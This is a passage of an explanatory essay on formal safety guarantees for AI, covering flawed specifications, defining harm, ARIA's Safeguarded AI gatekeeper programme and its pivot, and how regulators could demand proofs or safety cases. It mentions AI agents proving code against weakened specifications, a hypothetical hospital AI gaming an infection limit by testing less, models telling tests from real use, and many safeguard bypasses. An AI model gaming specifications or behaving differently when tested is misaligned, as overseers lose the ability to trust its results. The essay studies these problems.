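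Proving programs against these specifications revealed only about half of the mistakes. For most of the others, the AI agents produced a program and a valid proof that it met the flawed specification. Claude Opus 4.6 did this 34 times, and it happened more often when the mistake weakened the specification. That makes sense, because a specification that is too strong blocks the proof and leads people to look for the reason, whereas one that is too weak makes the proof easier. Getting a proof in three minutes may make this worse, because someone who spends months on a proof has plenty of time to notice that the theorem is odd.

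AI can also write specifications, and it is getting good at simple ones. Sosso and colleagues report that the best agent wrote an arguably valid specification for 98.8 percent of the CLEVER problems. Results are much more mixed when a model writes the specification, the program and the proof, as in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026). With one method, 86 of 100 programs by Kimi-K2.7-Code passed the verifier in one language, but only 17 of those had a specification that covered every requirement. In the model's best language, 86 passed and 76 of those had such a specification.

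Better models can't remove all the difficulty, because requests are often ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This could mean keeping a single 2, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Either specification is easy to write and to prove a program against, but only the user knows which one is right.

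### Catching an empty specification

Lahiri calls for *intent formalisation*, the automatic translation of what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check, and considers validating these specifications the central bottleneck. One can test a specification before any program exists by checking that it accepts correct pairs of inputs and outputs and rejects the same pairs when the output is altered.

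In the sorting example, the correct output for the input [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3]. Four altered outputs are [ ], [1, 2], [1, 1, 3] and [3, 1, 2]. Requiring the output to be in order rejects only the last of these, for a score of 25 percent. Also requiring each value to occur as often in the output as in the input raises the score to 100 percent. This kind of test exposed the flaw in the specification for common elements. Across the whole evaluation, it exposed three specifications with wrong labels and two inconsistent ones, all of which human reviewers had missed. How well the test works depends on how closely the altered outputs resemble real mistakes, and somebody has to know the correct outputs beforehand.

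A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent.

Other checks look at the form of the specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method for writing verified code and ran it on a set of simple Python problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs contained no claim about the result, so Dafny had confirmed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9 percent referred to a separately written specification. The rest weren't necessarily worthless, because a useful requirement can also be written in the program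 itself.

Passing this check doesn't guarantee much either. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list. Its specification, named "MaxCorrect", requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes. Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

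Provers can help find specifications that are too strong. In Vero, an agent that suspects a mistake can submit a proof that no program could meet the specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. These proofs exposed several errors that the human reviewers had missed. They can't expose a specification that is too weak, because many programs satisfy it.

Comparing a new specification with a trusted one can wrongly show that they match. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, so two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent even if they describe different tasks. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring an example program that provably meets each specification. The empty safety property in *Containment Verification* needs a similar check.

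### Writing down "harm"

For sorting, people can at least agree on the right specification once they see it. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications for much vaguer goals, and grade the ways of getting them by how much safety each would bring if it worked:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Instructions in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
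| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks decide when certain human concepts apply |
| 5 | Many parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

The sorting specification, the payment limit and the rule for the cart are all at level 3, as is nearly everything proved about software, including the VeriContest theorems. The scale doesn't rank the levels by feasibility, and nobody has anything close to level 7.

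A rule like "never give harmful advice" is hard to specify. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts about the person and the world, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined harm formally in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than a default level of wellbeing, and some other action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an AI agent manages a person's savings and the default is that the savings stay as they are. If the agent loses $100 that it could have kept safe, it harms the owner. If it declines to give the owner $100 of somebody else's money,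 it doesn't harm the owner, who is no worse off than the default. The definition needs a causal model, a measure of how good each outcome is for the person and a choice of default. People would have to supply all three before a verifier could apply the definition, and in many disputes about harm they disagree about the default.

At level 4, a network learns the difficult concept. A rule for a robot might be "the arm never moves while a person is within one metre", with a network deciding what counts as a person. If the network fails to recognise someone under a blanket, the arm may hit them while obeying the formal rule. Sometimes a specification for the whole system avoids the problem. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car doesn't hit a pedestrian" is fairly easy to state in a model that contains positions and speeds. Someone must still show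 that the car meets this specification despite the camera's mistakes.

Researchers also try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data from most sources wouldn't determine those preferences uniquely. If someone always takes the shortest way home and it leads through a park, an observer can't tell, however long they watch, whether the person likes parks or short walks.

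The remaining option is a proxy, something measurable that usually correlates with harm. *Goodhart's law* is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose an AI runs a hospital and must keep recorded infections below ten a month. Recorded infections normally track real ones, but the AI can meet the limit either by preventing infections or by testing fewer patients. A proof that it will meet the limit doesn't rule out the second method, because both satisfy the limit.

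Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification can in principle be satisfied completely, so that a system gains nothing by optimizing further. "Fewer than ten" meets this requirement better than "as few as possible". But if the AI also has to save money, it will look for the cheapest way to stay below ten, which may well be to test less. An AI that is better at finding such ways needs a more accurate specification.

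### The same problem in control theory

Control engineers routinely write safety specifications, usually as a set of states that count as failure. Suppose the cart is again 6 metres from the wall, moving at 4 metres per second with brakes of strength 2. It can stop 2 metres from the wall, so the safety filter does not intervene yet. But there is a bicycle 3 metres in front of the wall, and the failure set contains only the wall. Even if the cart brakes fully at once, it hits the bicycle at 2 metres per second. With the bicycle in the failure set, the spare distance would have been 6 − 3 − 4 = −1 metre, and the filter would have had to act earlier.

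Feedback doesn't help here, though it is the main advantage of control theory when a model is slightly wrong. The controller correctly measures the cart's speed and distance from the wall ten times a second, but it doesn't measure anything about the bicycle. The barrier function is still a valid proof that the cart won't hit the wall, just as the proof about the empty list is still valid.

Control theory tolerates errors better than formal proof does when the definition has the right variables but a slightly wrong number. If the wall is 10 centimetres closer than the engineers thought, a safety margin of 20 centimetres covers the mistake. A specification for a sorting program has no such margin, and leaving out a single requirement can let through a program that returns nothing. This difference comes more from the subject than from the method, though. A proof about distances can include a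 margin too, and no margin will help a control engineer who leaves bicycles out of the definition.

The methods also differ in when they reveal that a definition is too strict. If no program can meet a specification, the search for a proof fails before anyone uses the program, and an agent may even prove that the task is impossible. Engineers may notice an overly strict failure set only in operation, when the filter keeps stopping the cart unnecessarily. They can catch the worst cases earlier by computing the safe set, which will be empty or far too small.

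For language models, formal proof and control theory both often leave the definition of "safe" to a classifier. If the classifier has learned that polite text is harmless, a gatekeeper and a safety filter will both let through a polite but dangerous answer.

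## Public funding and rules based on quantified risk

According to *Science of Safe AI*, the AI industry gives safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, so governments have good reason to fund it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 framework, designed the programme and published its plan in February of that year. He wanted to build a gatekeeper, an AI system that works out what another AI's actions would do in the world and lets it act only within agreed limits. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis divides the work into three parts, each meant to refute an objection:

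| Objection | Planned demonstration | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Tools for writing models and specifications, with a proof checker | ARIA expanded it |
| An AI that provably meets a specification couldn't compete | A learned controller with proved bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled it |
| Nobody would use such an AI | An organisation that relies on one in its real operations | ARIA redirected it to cybersecurity |

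The first applications had to be in fields where scientists broadly agree on how the system works, can measure it well enough, and can predict it without tiny errors making the forecast unreliable. An electricity grid might meet these conditions, but Dickson's virus would not.

Dalrymple also hoped the programme would help bring about an agreement to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. He argued that countries and companies might join one if they believed that the restrictions would last less than 15 years and that guarded AI would meanwhile earn more than 5 percent of what unrestricted AI could. In his simplified model, joining is then each party's best choice as long as the others join too. He guessed that people expected 30 years and 3 percent, which would give nobody a reason to join, and he hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent.

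In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had also told colleagues that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants.

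ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. On its programme page, ARIA says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so an attacker who can download a similar model can use that instead.

Ammann then took over as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. The thesis moves the £18 million to the tools and describes timely international consensus on gatekeepers as "less likely". Ammann therefore wants to make society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. By late 2026, ARIA was inviting teams on its funding page to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacked each verified system. For a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect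 the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The programme ends in late 2027.

The theory work still draws on both formal proof and control theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on logic for verified machine learning and on supermartingale certificates, which use the averaging argument behind control theory's probabilistic bounds.

ARIA cancelled the programme before anyone had built the certified controller, so it hasn't shown whether gatekeepers can work, and it has left the second and third objections largely unanswered. ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. Dalrymple's remark about the applicants is harder to interpret, because he linked it to the falling value of the work, but weak proposals could have led him to the same expectation.

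The move to cybersecurity fits the sceptics' view of where proof is useful, since a model of software can be far more accurate than a model of a human body. ARIA gives other reasons for the move, mainly that the need is urgent and that results come faster in information technology.

### What a regulator could demand

Dalrymple and colleagues want an AI system to count as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. Tegmark and Omohundro draw an analogy with drug approval, where a company must satisfy the regulator before selling a new medicine.

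Drug approval is a good argument for making developers show that their systems are safe, but not for requiring formal proof. Drug regulators accept statistical evidence and weigh a medicine's risks against its benefits. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, so regulators keep watching for side effects after approval. AI systems are also harder to test than drugs because they may recognise that they are being tested. *Science of Safe AI* adds that existing trial methods are often inadequate for medical AI, because developers may retrain a system as new patient data arrive.

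A regulator could demand a proof, a probability below some threshold, or a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Suppose a company applies for a licence for the payment agent with the $100 budget.

- **A proof.** The company proves that the agent never spends more than $100. The proof doesn't show that the money goes to the right people.
- **A probability.** The company has to show that the agent pays a fraudster less than once in 10,000 payments. About 30,000 test payments without a mistake would support this with 95 percent confidence, as long as real fraudsters use the same tricks as those in the tests.
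- **A safety case.** The company combines the two results. If a mistake costs at most $100 and happens at most once in 10,000 payments, fraud costs at most one cent per payment on average. The company must also argue that the agent can't pay by another route and that the tests were realistic.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one type of evidence among several, including structured expert judgement. It advises reviewers to check that the proof is sound, that the tool behind it is trustworthy and that the verified model matches the system as built.

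Safety cases are the most practical of the three for a large AI model, because they can use whatever evidence exists. They are also the easiest to get wrong, because a regulator needs expertise to notice a gap in a persuasive argument, while a proof checker rejects an invalid proof automatically.

A strict demand for proof would currently amount to a ban on frontier models, because nobody can prove that they behave safely. Whether that is acceptable depends on how one resolves the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by more than 30 governments. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) explains that early action against a risk may be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. If developers bear the burden of proof, they have to delay a product while the evidence is unclear.

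### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

ARIA compared the guarantees it had in mind to the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). Regulators in both industries do use numerical limits. For large passenger aircraft, American and European guidance links the permitted probability of a failure to its consequences:

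| Worst consequence of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion comes from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one serious accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so each could occur at most once per billion hours.

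A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm this figure with test flights. Engineers instead list the ways each part can fail, measure how often it does, and calculate how often dangerous combinations will occur. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

This calculation doesn't work for software, because software fails from design errors rather than wear, and every copy has the same errors. Aviation regulators therefore don't ask manufacturers for the probability that flight software contains an error. Under the DO-178C standard, they require more rigorous development and checking for software whose errors would be more dangerous. A supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal proofs. A rule that required a one-in-a-billion figure for a language model would therefore be stricter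 than aviation regulators' requirements for ordinary software.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe damage to a reactor's core, and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. Engineers estimate these risks by combining the frequency of an initial fault with the chance that each safeguard fails. For example, if a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and its backup generators fail one time in 1,000, it loses all power about once in 20,000 years.

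This assumes that the two failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and the resulting tsunami flooded nearly all the generators. If only one grid failure in a hundred also disables the generators, the plant in the example loses all power about once in 1,800 years, 11 times as often as in the first calculation.

Nuclear regulators also combine numerical targets with formal methods. Around 1990, Canada's regulator withheld the licence for the Darlington power station until engineers had compared its shutdown software, line by line, with a mathematical description of what the software should do.

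Nobody has a comparable list of failure mechanisms for a language model or knows how often each occurs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. An attack that works can spread to thousands of users within days, whereas a generator's failure rate stays much the same from year to year. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* says that probabilistic risk assessment is not yet widely used for AI and that current measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

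### Official and expert assessments

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus repeats the 2025 edition's judgement that current methods can't give strong assurance about frontier systems. It calls the methods neither common nor practical for such systems, but says they could eventually support high-confidence assurances for some AI systems. Its section on quantitative verification drops the earlier remark about a "100% guarantee".

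More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition. Its steering committee included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who all co-authored the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, so its judgement is hard to dismiss as the view of outsiders.

The participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop considered probabilistic guarantees more feasible than worst-case proofs for complex systems. But they found such guarantees difficult to use in larger systems that combine AI with conventional software. A calculation like the one for aircraft would require using them this way. They also worried that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make a system less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow might be hit from behind.

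The 2026 International AI Safety Report adds that it has become harder to test models reliably before release, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. This weakens any probability threshold that developers can meet through testing alone.

Gekker and colleagues are more optimistic about proofs for the infrastructure around AI. They expect that people won't be able to watch most of what AI agents do, and their proposals include a proved limit on how much data an agent can send to outside networks. They acknowledge that formal verification can't remove every risk but think AI coding tools may make it practical on a large scale. The experts they consulted did not place formal verification among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

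### Laws and company policies in 2026

The main AI laws use numbers to define which models and harms they cover, but they don't set a limit on how likely harm may be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but these estimates can be qualitative.

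California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act does not require developers to show that the probability of such an incident is below a set threshold.

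Companies' own policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a model that could substantially help someone carry out cyberattacks, which a developer might treat as an unacceptable risk. Such a threshold specifies when the developer should add safeguards, but not how reliable they must be.

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. A safety case can include a proof or a probabilistic bound, but the framework doesn't require either.

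A regulator could require proofs for parts of a safety case without waiting for anyone to verify the model. For example, a developer might have to prove that the system can't exceed a limit on spending or uploaded data, and support its claims about the model's advice with tests and expert judgement.
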